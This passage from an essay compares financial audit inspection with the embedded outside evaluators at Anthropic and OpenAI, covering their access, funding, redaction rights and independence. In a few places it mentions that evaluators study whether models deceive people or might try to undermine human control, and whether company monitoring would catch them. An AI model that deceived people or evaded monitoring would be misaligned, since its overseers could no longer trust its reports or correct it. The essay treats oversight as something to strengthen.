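Brundage also sees financial auditing as a warning. He has suggested paying for AI audits through a pooled industry fund, or under a rule that "auditees can pay but not select", according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). He is most confident that an explicit policy would be better than drifting into reliance on the audited companies' money and weak standards. AVERI itself refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives, but accepts free use of models from six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI.

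Cotra doubts that there is enough to audit against yet. PCAOB inspectors compare an audit with written standards, but AI developers don't make standardised claims about risk that someone could cleanly verify. There is also no settled method for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a partial answer, in which developers make specific safety claims and outside evaluators try to verify or falsify them. This would give evaluators something like an audit opinion to examine. They would also have to agree on how much evidence is enough, which accountants and inspectors still argue about after decades of written standards.

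### The assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) put the team at six people. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They study questions such as whether models deceive people and whether the company's monitoring would detect it. None of these evaluators checks work that customers have delegated to AI, but the terms they work under show what outside inspection of AI looks like without a law like the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

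An audit firm has no say in which audits the PCAOB inspects, whereas OpenAI and its assessors agree on a scope. According to terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), METR sets its own priorities, but only within OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and the access the two have agreed. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its staff can ask for more access during their six weeks, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI must also approve the staff. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so readers can at least see the limits.

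METR's access at Anthropic seems broader. According to a Ukrainian news report, Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, its team has company laptops and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident inspectors that regulators place in large banks. Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

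METR's first major report after the announcement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the report, rather than only the narrow categories it described in October. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Readers know this because METR had the right to tell them, but they can't judge for themselves whether the evidence supports the conclusions.

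That was not true of an earlier METR exercise at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the text notes it. The difference may simply come from the subject, since evidence of how fast a company's research is moving is unusually valuable to competitors. Reuters reported in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and that trade secrets can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk.

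OpenAI's assessors face further limits on what they can publish. Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its full findings. The PCAOB also withholds some information, such as clients' names, but an audit firm can't decide on its own to remove the evidence for a Part I.A finding.

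The PCAOB gets most of its money from fees that the law imposes on public companies and brokers, so the firms it inspects can't cut off its income. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its November report but used free access to Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Transluce also takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers its computing costs.

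Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting firm that also evaluates its models. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding such work, and that there are no standards for what evaluators may see or how they should report. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's fees, but like an audit firm, it has a reason to keep the client.

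The clearest difference is that audit inspections have legal force. An audit firm that refuses inspection can lose the right to audit public companies, whereas the assessors have access only by agreement. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) concludes that METR is not, because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also argues that METR's disclosed social ties to AI company staff would probably disqualify it under the independence rules for accountants. The point about authority is hard to dispute, but METR has published facts that Anthropic might have preferred to keep private, including the extent of the redactions, and ending its access now would attract attention.

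Customers who delegate work to agents also lack the PCAOB's statutory powers, but they can get some of them by contract. An agreement with the seller could require complete logs, let the customer's reviewer choose the tasks without notice, stop the seller from training on the measurement sample, and allow customers to share their results. If several companies had the same agent's work reviewed under one evidence rule, they could pool their random samples and soon judge the agent on far more than 50 ordinary tasks.
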